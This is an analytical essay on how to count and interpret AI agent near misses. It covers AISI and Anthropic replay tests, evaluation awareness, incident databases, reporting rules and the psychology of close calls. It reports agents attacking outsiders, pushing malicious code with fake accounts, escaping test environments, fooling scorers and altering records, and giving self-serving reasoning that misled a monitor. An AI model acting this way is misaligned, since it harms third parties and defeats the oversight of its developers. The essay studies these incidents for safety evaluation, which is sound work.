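| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Harmful or out of scope |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

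The last two models have the same rate, but they are probably not equally safe. Opus 5.5 mostly stopped because, according to its written reasoning, an attack would be harmful or outside its task. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it had met or expected a practical difficulty, such as being unable to create an account. It sometimes got as far as developing and testing an attack, which Opus 5.5 never did. An easier target might lead GPT-5.5 to attack but should make little difference to Opus 5.5.

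The same reasoning makes Mythos 5's 60% attack rate look worse. If obstacles stopped it in even half of the other runs, it would have attacked in 80% without them. The 8% rate for Opus 4.8 is probably too low because, in 153 of its 200 runs, the model ran out of room for more text before the exercise ended.

Obstacles may also help explain why the rate rose with capability, from 8% for Opus 4.8 to 60% for Mythos 5, and from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra. A more capable model overcomes difficulties that stopped an earlier one. If this is right, the next model could be more dangerous even if it is no more willing to cause harm.

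The last column of the table can also make a model look more principled than it is. Suppose two models are equally willing to attack, and each would hold back on principle in 30 runs out of 100. The weaker one can't overcome the obstacles in the other 70 runs, so it never attacks and mostly cites obstacles. The stronger one overcomes them all, attacks 70 times, and cites principle every time it stops. It looks more principled only because the runs in which it didn't hold back on principle ended in attacks.

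So GPT-6 Astra isn't necessarily more scrupulous than GPT-5.5 just because it usually cited harm or scope when it stopped. Testers could compare the two by making the attack equally easy for both and counting again how often each cites those reasons.

### Did newer models improve, or did they notice the test?

Mythos 5.1, Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 attacked far less often than Mythos 5 in AISI's scenarios. The result was similar in Anthropic's replays, where newer models began the attack between 0% and 13% of the time. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two organisations disagree about the reason. Anthropic suggests better training may have helped, while AISI says it can't rule out that the newer models behaved well because they recognised a test.

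Evaluation awareness means recognising that a situation is a test. Mythos 5 mentioned that the exercise might be a test of its conduct in only 2% of runs, but it identified this purpose 45% of the time when AISI asked afterwards. AISI found much higher evaluation awareness in the newer Anthropic models.

Suppose a newer model suspects a test in 80% of runs and never attacks in those, but attacks in 10% of the rest. AISI would measure an attack rate of 2%. If the model met the same situations in ordinary work and never suspected a test, it would attack in 10% of them. AISI couldn't use the overall rate alone to tell this model from one that attacks 2% of the time whether or not it suspects a test.

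The size of the fall gives some support to Anthropic. Suppose that awareness explains all of it, so that a newer model never attacks when it suspects a test but otherwise attacks as often as Mythos 5, in 60% of runs. Opus 5 would then have to suspect a test in all but about one run in 60 to bring its overall rate down to 1%, and Mythos 5.1 in all but one in 180 to reach 0.3%. Awareness that complete is possible, particularly since a model may suspect a test without writing it down, but it is a lot to assume. It is more likely that training and awareness both contributed.

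The blogger cheema (2026) makes a similar complaint in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, about Anthropic's report on a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic examined the model's internal activity as well as its words. In 43% of the transcripts from its automated audits, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1, it found signs that the model had treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice. According to cheema, Anthropic said little or nothing about whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. That omission matters more than the percentage, because awareness of a test wouldn't bias the results if it didn't change the model's behavior.

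### If the model thinks nobody is real

A model can also suspect that its surroundings are simulated without thinking that anyone is testing its conduct. This would tend to bias the results in the other direction, because a model that believes no real person is at risk may attack more freely. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of its runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and fewer than 10% for the other models. Astra's 32% in the new scenarios may therefore overstate what it would do to real people. AISI considered the problem serious enough to leave Astra out of its main analysis of the replays.

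A model's claim that its target was simulated is still not a good reason to dismiss an attack. Mythos 5 made the same claim in July, when the target was a real person. Järviniemi and colleagues report that OpenAI found signs of such beliefs in 0.76% of its internal traffic, which was real work. They recommend treating bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence even if the model seems to have recognised the simulation. That is sensible, especially for Astra, because its attacks were outside its instructions whether or not the target was real.

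### Who interpreted the evidence

The stated reasons for stopping come from the models' own written reasoning, and AISI acknowledges that it isn't clear how to check them. They are hard to trust because Mythos 5's reasoning was found to be biased in its own favour. The main replay results are more reliable, because AISI changed the notes and counted what the model did, regardless of what it wrote. Replays could also test the stated reasons. For example, if a model says it stopped because it couldn't create an account, testers could give it one and see whether it continues.

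Biased reasoning is also a problem for safeguards. Anthropic concluded that one of its monitors would probably not have flagged Mythos 5 in one of the company's own incidents, because the model's reasoning made its actions sound legitimate.

AI models also did much of the investigating. Claude Opus 5 simulated the environment in AISI's scenarios and classified the models' behavior, and it was also one of the eight models tested. Anthropic used a Claude model to simulate the responses in its longer replays, and relied on automatic classifiers that it couldn't fully check by hand. If a Claude model tends to overlook a certain kind of excuse, it might do so both as the agent and as the judge.

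Replays are also less fair to models other than the one involved in the incident. When a newer model continues Mythos 5's run, it inherits notes from an attack that it might never have started. This could make it look more dangerous than it is, or safer if finding an attack already under way makes it more cautious. The 100 scenarios avoid some of this problem because they don't continue an actual attack. But AISI designed them to resemble the incident, and each began with a record of failure, so Mythos 5's 60% rate applies to hacking exercises that are going badly. AISI says its findings provide no evidence about how models behave in other kinds of work.

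Both organisations have a stake in the conclusions, since AISI ran the test that went wrong and Anthropic built the model. They also shared their findings as they worked, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two investigators who worked independently. AISI is giving METR the transcripts for a separate review.

### Rates too low to observe

Opus 5.5 never attacked in 300 runs. If the runs were independent, its true rate could be as high as 1%, because a model with that rate would get through 300 runs without an attack about one time in 20. But the runs weren't fully independent, since AISI used each scenario three times. A company whose agents face such situations a million times a year needs to know whether the rate is 1 in 200 or 1 in 200 million, and 300 runs are too few to tell which.

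Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, proposed a way to forecast such rates from a much smaller test. Some prompts are far more likely than others to draw out a bad response, so they estimate the probability that the model will produce the behaviour in question for each prompt. They can sometimes do this even when the probability is tiny, because a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Researchers can use those probabilities to calculate the chance of a particular response without waiting for it to appear.

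Researchers looked at the most dangerous prompts in a sample and found that the worst one gets more dangerous, in a predictable way, as the sample grows. They used extreme value theory, which traffic engineers apply to near collisions, to extend this trend to larger numbers of prompts. Their forecasts worked for up to about a thousand times as many prompts as they had tested, for behaviours that included giving dangerous chemical instructions and seeking power.

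Suppose the worst of 100 prompts has a 1 in 100 million chance of drawing out the behaviour, and the worst of 1,000 has a 1 in a million chance. The number of zeros has fallen by a quarter, from eight to six. If it keeps falling by a quarter with each tenfold increase in prompts, the worst of 100,000 will have a chance of about 1 in 2,400. A tester who tried each of the first 1,000 prompts once would almost certainly not have seen the behaviour.

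The method is harder to apply to something like the July attack. An agent can carry out an attack over thousands of steps and in many different ways, so it isn't enough to calculate the probability of one particular text. The forecast also assumes that the prompts people use later will resemble the ones in the test. That would be false if, for example, a company started giving its agents impossible tasks.

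Investigators can also use replays to estimate a low attack rate by dividing the attack into stages. Suppose an agent chooses a target outside its task in 20 of 2,000 full runs. Investigators restart it 100 times from each of those 20 points, and it goes on to attack in 20 of the resulting 2,000 replays. The estimated rate is 1/100 × 1/100, or 1 in 10,000. Without replays, they would need about 200,000 full runs to see 20 attacks. Precursor analysis uses the same arithmetic, but replays let investigators measure how often the second stage follows the first instead of relying on expert judgement. They need many different starting points because a single record may be unusual.

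Researchers have more recently tried to make the test resemble ordinary use. A September 2026 OpenAI report, cited by Järviniemi and colleagues, includes a forecast of misaligned behaviour based on simulations of the company's internal use of Codex. Scenarios drawn from real work are better for estimating how often such behaviour occurs in general than scenarios modelled on an incident. But they may include few situations like the one in AISI's test, where the agent had an open internet connection and, because of a mistake in its instructions, little or no chance of succeeding within the rules. Such a forecast could therefore miss another attack like that one.

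### What a replay measures

On the probabilistic account, a replay measures a conditional probability, the chance that the model will attack given everything up to the point where it restarts. Anthropic's 83% shows that the July attack was likely once the run had reached that point, but not how often a fresh run gets there. Anthropic also chose this record because an attack had followed. Other runs may have reached a similar point with a much lower chance of attack, and nobody would have picked them for study.

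AISI changes the actual situation a little at a time to find the nearest version in which the attack doesn't happen. On the modal account, this comes close to measuring a distance that philosophers only imagine. But the number of edits doesn't measure that distance, since one explicit order had far more effect than 16 pieces of information. The result also depends on where the replay starts. Adding one thought is usually enough to prevent the attack if only the early part of the run is held fixed, but 16 edits are not enough if everything is held fixed up to the moment before the model submits the code.

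Chance causes a deeper problem for the modal account. In 17% of Anthropic's early replays, the attack didn't begin, even though the record was unchanged and only the model's random choice of words differed. A world without the attack was therefore about as close to the actual one as a world can be. By the same reasoning, a model that attacks in one replay out of 1,000 is as close to attacking as one that attacks in 999 out of 1,000. The modal account can't rank these two models, although the difference matters to anyone deciding whether to release them. Modal reasoning is more useful for deciding what to change in a replay, for example whether to remove the obstacles that stopped GPT-5.5.

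Neither kind of replay measures how close the malicious code came to getting into the project, because that depended on the maintainer. Researchers could show the same code and messages to 100 maintainers who had agreed to be in a study, and count how many approved the code. But maintainers who know they are in a study will probably read more carefully than usual, so the researchers would have to account for evaluation awareness in people too.

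## How much does it matter which near misses are found and counted?

Anthropic found the first three of its models' break-ins within a day of starting to look for them, on 23 July 2026, although the earliest had happened in April. A week before the search, Anthropic knew of no real companies that Claude had hacked during tests.

The number of incidents people know about depends on three things:

expected count = number of chances × rate per chance × share of incidents that someone finds and reports.

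Suppose two companies each report ten near misses. The first ran 1,000 tests, had a near miss in one of every 100, and found all ten. The second ran a million tests, had a near miss in one of every 10,000, and found a tenth of the near misses. The second company's near-miss rate is a hundred times lower, but it had 100 near misses in total and did not find 90 of them.

### Three in 141,000, or four in 481 million?

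In July, Anthropic counted three incidents in 141,006 test runs, or one in 47,000. By September, it had searched about 481 million records and counted four incidents in total, or one in 120 million. The second rate is more than 2,500 times lower, but this doesn't mean the models had become safer. Anthropic had searched about 3,400 times as many records and counted only one more incident.

The two searches covered different kinds of records. Anthropic chose the 141,006 runs because they were hacking tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. The 481 million records also included training exercises, tests unrelated to hacking and the logs of helper agents. Most of these probably had little or no chance of producing a break-in. An automatic first pass looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and picked out 9.2 million records, or 1.9%, for closer review.

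Each rate answers a different question:

| Question | Cases to count | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How common are break-ins across all the records Anthropic searched? | 481 million records | 1 in 120 million |
| How often did a hacking test with possible internet access lead to one? | 141,006 runs | 1 in 47,000 |
| How often does Mythos 5 act against outsiders in AISI's exercise, with an open connection? | 43 runs | About 1 in 5 |

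The first row isn't relevant to deciding whether to run another hacking test with an open connection. The second may also be too broad, because it includes every run in which Claude could have reached the internet, and some of those may not have had a working connection. If only 2,000 did, the rate for those runs would be about 1 in 670. The third row fits the question best, but it has only 43 cases, and they weren't all independent. None of the rows gives a rate for customers, who use Claude with filters that these tests left out.

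A modal theorist faces a similar choice when deciding which facts to hold fixed. Holding the open connection fixed is much like counting only the runs that had one. But adding 480 million harmless records doesn't change the modal theorist's verdict, because the nearest world with a break-in is as close as before. This is an advantage if a company pads its figures, for example by running another 481 million arithmetic exercises to halve its incident rate. It is a drawback for anyone who needs to know how many break-ins to expect next year. Reference classes also make disagreements easier to settle, because two people who prefer different classes can each publish their figures and a third can check both.

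The first search missed a set of records involving internet access, and Anthropic found the fourth incident, from January, only while gathering material for METR. The wider search then found all four again and nothing else as serious. That is reassuring, but four cases are too few to test a search well. A search that catches only half of all incidents would still catch all four about 6% of the time.

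The wider search also relied on Claude to review the records the first pass had picked out. In the PyPI incident, Mythos 5's excuses would have misled the monitor, which flagged about 1% of the model's actions when it could read the model's reasoning and about 50% when it couldn't. A reviewer with the same weakness might overlook an incident if the agent had explained itself well.

### When 1,200 agents are not 1,200 trials

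About 700 of the 1,200 agents on OpenAI's message board, or 58%, joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents read one another's messages, followed one another's plans and sometimes gave in to one another's pressure, so their decisions weren't independent. An agent that joined because another had recruited it adds little evidence beyond the recruiter's own conduct. The margin of error on the 58% is therefore larger than the roughly 3 percentage points it would be if each agent had decided independently.

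Statisticians have a rough correction for this. Let r be the correlation between any two agents' decisions, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they are always the same. Then n agents provide about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. If r is only 0.05, then 1,200 agents are worth about 20, and the margin of error grows to about 22 percentage points. Adding agents hardly helps, because the formula can never exceed 1/r. A million agents with the same correlation would still be worth only 20.

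Correlation matters even more when nothing goes wrong. Suppose each agent has a 1% chance of attacking. If 1,200 agents decide independently, the chance that none attacks is about 6 in a million, so a test with no attacks would be excellent evidence that the true rate is below 1%. If they all do whatever the first one does, the chance of no attacks is 99%, so the same result is almost no evidence of a lower rate. The average number of attackers is 12 in both cases, but in the second it comes from a 1% chance that all 1,200 attack.

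The right unit to count also depends on the question. We can study the 1,200, after correcting for correlation, to learn how readily agents join an attack that others have begun. But we have just one attack and a handful of earlier episodes from which to estimate how often a test like OpenAI's leads to such an attack.

Anthropic's incidents raise the same problem on a smaller scale. Four of the seven runs attacked the same company, and the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported cases, describes those four in one entry. An OECD monitor that works from news articles covers OpenAI's and Anthropic's cases together in a single entry, *AI Agents Escape Containment and Hack External Systems, Prompting Congressional Scrutiny* (2026). *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists as unresolved whether a recurring failure should count as one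 incident or many. All seven runs may be close to a single case for estimating how often a laboratory leaves a connection open by mistake, since the same outside partner built every exercise.

### Counting what people happened to notice

METR's total of 44 incidents is the best-known count of AI agents acting against their users' intentions. It began with a report in May 2026 for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* explains where the cases came from:

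- Eighteen came from METR's own tests. It had found more than 100 solutions that it judged to be cheating and picked the ones it thought most interesting after a quick review.
- Twenty-four came from public documents. Anthropic had published 21 of these in the reports that accompany its models, and OpenAI had published three.
- Companies shared the other two anonymously.

If METR had included every case of cheating it found, the total would have been above 120. Anthropic's models account for 21 of the public cases, seven times as many as OpenAI's, and Google's and Meta's account for none. The difference is more likely due to Anthropic publishing more detail than to its models being worse. Counting the 21 cases against Anthropic would give every company a reason to publish less.

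None of the 44 agents took effective steps to disable monitors or erase evidence from its records, so METR infers that routine monitoring could have caught all of them. This is true of these 44, but an agent that had erased the evidence would probably not be in the collection. METR acknowledges that it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies didn't report or didn't catch.

In September, Mills (2026) gave a much larger number in *Scoop*, an Axios report based on unnamed sources. Mills wrote that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents, including both failed and successful attempts. Some came from tests that deliberately provoke bad behaviour. Mills took the number as a sign that the problem was orders of magnitude more complex than the public knew.

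According to the same report, companies carry out hundreds of thousands of test runs or more. Twenty thousand incidents would be 10% of 200,000 runs but only 0.02% of 100 million. Mills also cites Anthropic's figure that Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of runs in which it couldn't solve the task any other way. At that rate, a million such runs would produce 15,000 attempts. The incident total shows that more happened than the companies had disclosed, which matters for judging their openness, but we can't use it to judge whether a given model is more dangerous than last year's.

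Public databases have less information to work with, because they depend largely on what journalists report. The AI Incident Database held 1,200 incidents in October 2025. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains that a rise in the database's count may reflect more danger per use, more use or more press attention, and that the count alone doesn't show which. One of the database's posts described deepfake fraud as a "default business model". Four days later, a Guardian headline presented this as a study's finding.

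Self-driving cars are the exception because California requires companies that test them on public roads to report collisions and has records of the miles they drive, so researchers can calculate collisions per mile. For deepfakes, Abraham and colleagues had to estimate use from the number of programmers who had bookmarked the software. They concluded that statistical models were not enough on their own and that expert panels should interpret the figures, as public health agencies do when data on a disease are patchy.

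Researchers can avoid much of this difficulty by choosing the records first and looking for incidents afterwards. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* evaluated 8,600 real transcripts of AI agents writing software. In 1.9% of the public sessions, it found severe cases of agents weakening a monitoring or review process without permission. That figure may be wrong if the automatic judges made mistakes, but it is a rate, and someone can repeat the measurement next year.

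### What companies have to report

According to Sidhu and colleagues, no widely adopted system collects AI near misses. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses. Existing rules and databases define an incident differently, and most of their definitions don't cover AISI's near miss, in which an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project.

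| Rule or database | What it covers | Would AISI's near miss count? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Serious harm that has happened, including serious security breaches | Probably not |
| California's SB 53 | Mainly deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm; also some deception of the developer | Probably not, since the agent deceived outsiders |
| AI Kill Switch Act (proposed) | A short list of grave events outside structured testing | No |
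| AI Incident Database | Alleged harm or near harm | Yes |

Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code must report a serious incident within 2 to 15 days, depending on its severity, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it (Future of Life Institute, 2025). They must also explain the chain of events and the root cause. The code asks for data on related near misses, but only as part of a report on a serious incident. Regulators will therefore learn about near misses that preceded a serious incident but not about similar ones that led to nothing, and could easily conclude that a certain kind of near miss always leads to a serious incident.

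SB 53 comes closer to covering near misses. Developers must report a model that uses deception against them to get round their controls or monitoring when this materially increases the risk of a catastrophe, even if nobody is hurt. The law exempts deception in tests designed to bring it out. OpenAI's agents tried to fool their scorer and alter records of what they had done, in a test designed to measure hacking. This was arguably reportable, but that depends on whether the risk of catastrophe had materially increased, which people disagree about. *Autonomous hacks show gap in US frontier AI risk response* (Whitford, 2026) identifies the resulting problem as how to deal with serious testing incidents that pose no imminent catastrophic risk.

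The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, has the broadest exemption. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, developers would have to report events such as ten or more deaths, $100 million in damage or a model sabotaging an order to shut down, but only if these happened outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave. The sponsors cited the attack on Hugging Face when they introduced the bill, but that attack arose from a structured test and may well have been exempt. The draft dates from three days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, so its drafters may not have had such a case in mind.

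Some exemption for tests is reasonable. A company that deliberately provokes bad behaviour will find plenty of it, and a duty to report every case would overwhelm regulators with reports and discourage testing. But all the best-documented near misses of 2026 happened in tests, so exempting every test would leave them out. A narrower exemption could cover only misbehaviour that didn't reach a person or system outside the test. It would still count AISI's case and the attack on Hugging Face, while probably excluding most of Mills's tens of thousands of cases.

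Where no rule applies, the company decides how much the public learns. Fortune (2026) argued that the limits on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack showed the need for a regulator that could compel companies to hand over evidence. In a letter to OpenAI published by Capitol Releases, a senator asked for a list of every escape and quoted a staff member who had told Time magazine that related incidents had been happening "for a while". Investigators can't count on the agents to report each other either. When METR searched the message board's users, it found only three to six examples of an agent even briefly considering alerting a human, according to Platformer.

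### If nobody is left to keep the record

Some disasters could be missing from the record because they would have left no one to record them. The physicist Milan Ćirković and the philosophers Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom described this problem in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), where "anthropic" means "having to do with observers" and doesn't refer to the company. However common planet-sterilising asteroid impacts are, we can't find one in the Earth's recent past, because if one had happened we wouldn't be here to look for it. The larger and more recent a catastrophe, the less likely we would be here to find evidence of it.

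Let P be the probability that a catastrophe happens and Q the probability that observers survive it. Among the histories that still contain observers, the share with the catastrophe in their past is:

PQ / (PQ + 1 − P).

If P is 50% and Q is 10%, this share is about 9%. Observers who estimated the danger from how often they found such a catastrophe in their past would underestimate it by a factor of more than five. As Q approaches zero, so does the share, no matter how high P is.

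People have applied the same reasoning to nuclear war. In October 1962, Vasily Arkhipov, an officer on a Soviet submarine that American ships were harassing near Cuba, opposed firing a nuclear torpedo. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged correctly that it was a false alarm. Each time, someone stopped the incident before it led to nuclear war. But if such a war would have killed everyone, historians in any possible history would find the same record, whether officers like Petrov fail at one alarm in a hundred or one in two.

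In the example with two safeguards, the estimated risk was only 1% after eighty near misses, because safeguard B had held every time. If B's failure would have killed all observers, a believer in the anthropic shadow would not count those successes as evidence that B is reliable. B's estimated failure rate would stay at 10% while A's rose to 90%, and the estimated risk would be 9%. We could still learn from near misses how often the early safeguards fail, but we would learn nothing about the last one.

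One objection is that a nuclear war probably wouldn't kill everyone. If the chance of a war is 50% and the chance that a war leaves survivors is 90%, then 47% of the histories with observers contain a war, which is close to 50%. We might instead weight each history by how many people are left in it. If a war would kill half of all people, the figure is 33%. The absence of a nuclear war is then mostly ordinary evidence about how likely one was.

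A more basic objection comes from the philosopher John Leslie's story of a man who faces a firing squad of fifty marksmen, all of whom miss. He couldn't have observed his own death, but he would be foolish to conclude that his survival needs no explanation. He was much more likely to survive if the marksmen meant to miss, so his survival is strong evidence that they did.

The same goes for the Cold War. Suppose someone in 1950 thinks it equally likely that the yearly chance of a war that kills everyone is 1% or 5%. The chance of surviving 75 years is about 47% in the first case and 2% in the second, a likelihood ratio of 22. If she is still alive in 2025, she should lower her probability of the 5% figure from 50% to about 4%. According to the anthropic shadow argument, she should leave it at 50%, even though she could have said in 1950 what she would conclude from surviving.

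In *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too* (2023), Jessica Taylor goes further and argues that the anthropic shadow argument fails under both leading rules for reasoning from one's own existence. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (2019), Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall used the age of our species to put the yearly risk of extinction from natural causes below 1 in 14,000. They considered survivorship bias and judged it unlikely to affect their result.

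I find Leslie's reasoning convincing for nuclear war, because people were alive at the start and could have bet on the outcome. His reasoning is less clearly right for the deep past, when nobody existed to be surprised. An asteroid that wiped out our distant ancestors would have left no one in the position of the man facing the firing squad.

### Which AI harms could hide themselves?

Most AI harms would leave plenty of people alive to record them. If the maintainer had accepted the malicious code from AISI's agent, the project's users would still have been alive to discover it. People would also survive to record a poisoned download from Hugging Face, a stolen database or even an attack that killed thousands, so the anthropic shadow doesn't arise for these harms. A clean record is good evidence of safety if there were many chances for harm and people looked carefully.

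Only an AI catastrophe that killed everyone could produce the full effect, because anyone who can ask whether AI has caused human extinction will find that it hasn't. A takeover in which AI systems left people alive but controlled what they could find out might have a similar effect, since nobody could write an accurate history of it.

A milder version of this problem arises without a catastrophe, when an agent deletes its logs or a victim never notices a break-in. Investigators can address this by keeping a second set of records where agents can't reach them. They can also plant fake incidents and count how many their searches find, but nobody can run a similar check for extinction.

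In estimating the risk of an AI catastrophe, the small number of chances for one so far is a bigger problem than the anthropic shadow. Suppose the yearly risk is either 1% or 10%. A year without a catastrophe has a probability of 99% in the first case and 90% in the second, so it shifts the odds toward 1% by a factor of only 1.1, even if we accept Leslie's argument about survival. Ten such years would shift them by a factor of 2.6, but only if the models of the tenth year were no more dangerous than those of the first.

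## Why is the same near miss read as a warning and as reassurance?

After a hurricane narrowly misses a town, one resident thinks the town was lucky and buys flood insurance, while her neighbour thinks hurricanes tend to miss the town and lets his policy lapse. *Near-losses in insurance markets* (Heinrich, Seifert and Then, 2019) cites field data published in 1978 suggesting that people who escape flood damage by luck tend to let their insurance lapse.

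Staff at an AI company have to make a similar judgement when an agent gets partway to causing serious harm. Between May and early July 2026, OpenAI's staff saw several signs of trouble, and the work continued or soon resumed after each one. Psychologists have studied why people carry on after narrow escapes, and some of the reasons are better than others.

### Taking more risk after a narrow escape

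Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, argued that organisations seem to learn from obvious failures but find it harder to learn from events where luck helped prevent one. In one experiment, students ran a simulated space mission day by day, consulting estimates of how much damage the vehicle's wheels might suffer. Every student saw data on failures, but only one group also read a paragraph about near misses. That group made riskier choices than the students who had not read it.

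The way a near miss is described can affect whether people read it as a warning or as reassurance. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) found that people took more risks when a near miss was described as a disaster that could have happened but did not, and fewer when it was described as a disaster that almost happened. Their explanation is that the first description makes the system seem resilient, while the second makes it seem vulnerable.

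The same researchers found the reassuring effect again with hurricanes and floods in *Why Near‐Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* (Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin, 2011). Both professional risk experts and the general public became less protective, according to Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security*, so expertise alone doesn't seem to prevent the effect. In Dillon and Tinsley's *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (2015), people who read about an earlier hurricane that did no harm were less likely to protect themselves than people who read nothing or people who read about a near miss with obvious bad effects. The first group had become more optimistic, but their general willingness to take risks had not changed.

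Someone who hears about visible damage learns more about the storm than someone who doesn't, so their different reactions need not come from wording alone. If a falling tree crushed the car next door, it is reasonable to worry about one's own trees.

Heinrich and colleagues removed this complication by telling people the exact odds. In their experiment, 160 people watched a wheel with 18 fields, one of which cost them 18 units of experimental money. Over 18 rounds, they could buy or sell insurance against the loss. Sometimes the wheel stopped right next to the losing field, but everyone knew that the chance of losing on the next spin was still 1 in 18, so they had no reason to value insurance differently after a near miss.

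Near misses did not significantly change what people said the insurance was worth to them. But when they traded in a market, buyers offered about a quarter of a unit more after a near miss, on an average offer of about 2.2 units. These buyers became more cautious, unlike Dillon and Tinsley's participants, who had become less cautious. Heinrich and colleagues suggest that buyers may have raised their offers because they expected others to do so.

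Wu, van Dijk and colleagues (2017), in *On the Counterfactual Nature of Gambling Near‐misses*, used a similar wheel in two experiments with 51 and 104 people. People felt luckier when the wheel stopped next to a heavy penalty. They then bet more cautiously if it had stopped just before the penalty and less cautiously if it had stopped just after, although the next spin carried the same risk in both cases.

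The evidence that near misses falsely reassure people comes mainly from imagined storms and space missions, where people have to judge the danger for themselves. Those situations are closer to what an AI company's staff face than a wheel with known odds is, but these studies don't support a general rule that near misses make people reckless. Some people are also more easily reassured than others. *A Polytomous Item Response Theory Model for Measuring Near-Miss Appraisal* describes a ten-question scale, developed with 298 respondents, that helps predict how someone will respond to a near miss in a disaster scenario.

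### What makes an outcome feel close?

A feeling of closeness doesn't exactly follow either modal closeness or probability, so we can't rely on it as a rough measure of risk.

In *Propensities and Counterfactuals* (1990), Kahneman and Varey distinguished between how likely an outcome was before an episode began and where events seemed to be heading as it unfolded. They argued that people rely much more on the second when they say that something almost happened. If a footballer's penalty kick skims the post on its way in, we say she almost missed, even if she rarely misses.

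In *Understanding “almost”*, Gerstenberg and Tenenbaum tested what sort of distance people mean when they say something "almost" happened. They showed 40 people pictures of a boy throwing a ball towards a target, sometimes with a wall in the way. A ball could stop at the wall, right beside the target, and still have needed a much harder throw to get over. People's judgements of whether the ball "almost reached the target" followed the extra force needed (correlation 0.94) more closely than the distance left on the ground (0.82). This resembles modal closeness, because people judged how close the ball came by how much the cause would have had to change.

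In their darts experiment, another 40 people each saw a player's practice throws and then one throw that missed the centre of the board. People were more willing to say that the player "almost hit" the centre if the practice throws had been bad. Even when the dart landed well away from the centre, 15 of the 40 leaned towards "almost hit" for a poor player, compared with five for a good one. A hit therefore seemed closer when it had been less likely, which is the reverse of what a probabilistic ranking would give. This may partly reflect how people use "almost" in conversation, since saying it of a poor player is informative but saying it of a good one is mildly insulting.

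People also use "almost" and "easily" differently. The Psychonomic Society's *May the odds be ever in your favor!* describes experiments by Doan, Denison and Friedman with losing scratch cards, each showing three matching shapes and one that didn't match. The researchers revealed how many winning shapes were left under the unscratched squares. People were much more willing to say that the buyer "almost won" if one winning shape was left than if none was, but a second or third made little difference. Their agreement that the buyer "easily could have won" rose steadily with each extra shape.

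"Almost" therefore behaved roughly like modal closeness, which ignores how many nearby worlds contain the outcome, while "easily" followed probability. Pritchard designed the modal account to capture what people mean when they say that something bad could *easily* have happened, so this result is awkward for him. Friedman (2024), in *Up and down*, found the same difference whether the alternative was better or worse than what happened, so it is not limited to prizes that people just failed to win.

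The Norwegian psychologist Karl Halvor Teigen has shown that people's stories of good luck often describe rather unpleasant events that could have been worse. A driver who walks away from a wrecked car feels luckier than one who drove home without incident, even though the second driver was better off. Teigen also found that after a close call, people may judge that the outcome they avoided had been the more likely one. We can therefore infer from a survivor's sense of luck which alternative the survivor has in mind, but not how often drivers on that road crash.

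*Simplicity Effects in the Experience of Near-Miss* (2011) notes that people treat closeness as an objective fact about the situation. So when one engineer says "that was close" and another says "it was never going to happen," they can end up arguing about the facts, even though they agree on all of them and differ only in how close it felt.

### Close calls that suit a theory

Experts also disagree because they can use a close call to defend a failed prediction. In 1988 the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked specialists on the Soviet Union whether it would still exist in 1993. According to Bet On It's *Two Flawless Articles on Overconfidence*, experts who were at least 80% certain of their forecasts were right only 45% of the time. Those who were wrong often said that they had been almost right, since the coup against Gorbachev could have saved communism, but those who were right very rarely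 conceded that they had been almost wrong.

The two groups must be judging the coup by different standards. If it had a 40% chance of saving the Soviet Union, the experts who predicted survival were somewhat unlucky, and those who predicted collapse were lucky to the same extent. Some disagreement is still reasonable, because someone with good evidence that the Soviet economy was doomed also has reason to think a successful coup would only have delayed the end. But it is biased to demand much stronger evidence for the close calls one dislikes.

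We can apply the same test to AI. Someone who sees AISI's July incident as a warning will stress that one careless maintainer could have let the malicious code in. But when Anthropic replayed the early part of that run, the model didn't begin the attack in 17% of the replays, so the attack also might not have happened. A person who finds only one of these facts significant may be defending a theory they already hold.

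How people read a near miss also depends on what their organisation holds them responsible for. *Accountability and Close-Call Counterfactuals*, by Markman and Tetlock, describes an experiment in which some participants had to answer only for their results and others for how they had made their decisions. Those who had to answer for how they decided distinguished more sharply between winning clearly and nearly losing. A company that reviews decisions only when harm follows will give its staff little reason to notice near misses.

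### When is it rational to feel reassured?

A near miss is most simply reassuring when something people rely on has just passed a test. Suppose a resident thinks her house is equally likely to be sturdy or weak. A sturdy house survives a direct hit from a hurricane 90% of the time, and a weak one 50% of the time. If the hurricane hits and the house stands, she should raise the probability that it is sturdy from 50% to about 64%. If the hurricane turns aside at sea, the probability should stay at 50%, because the house was never tested. The town may be undamaged in both cases, which makes it easy to draw the same comfort from them.

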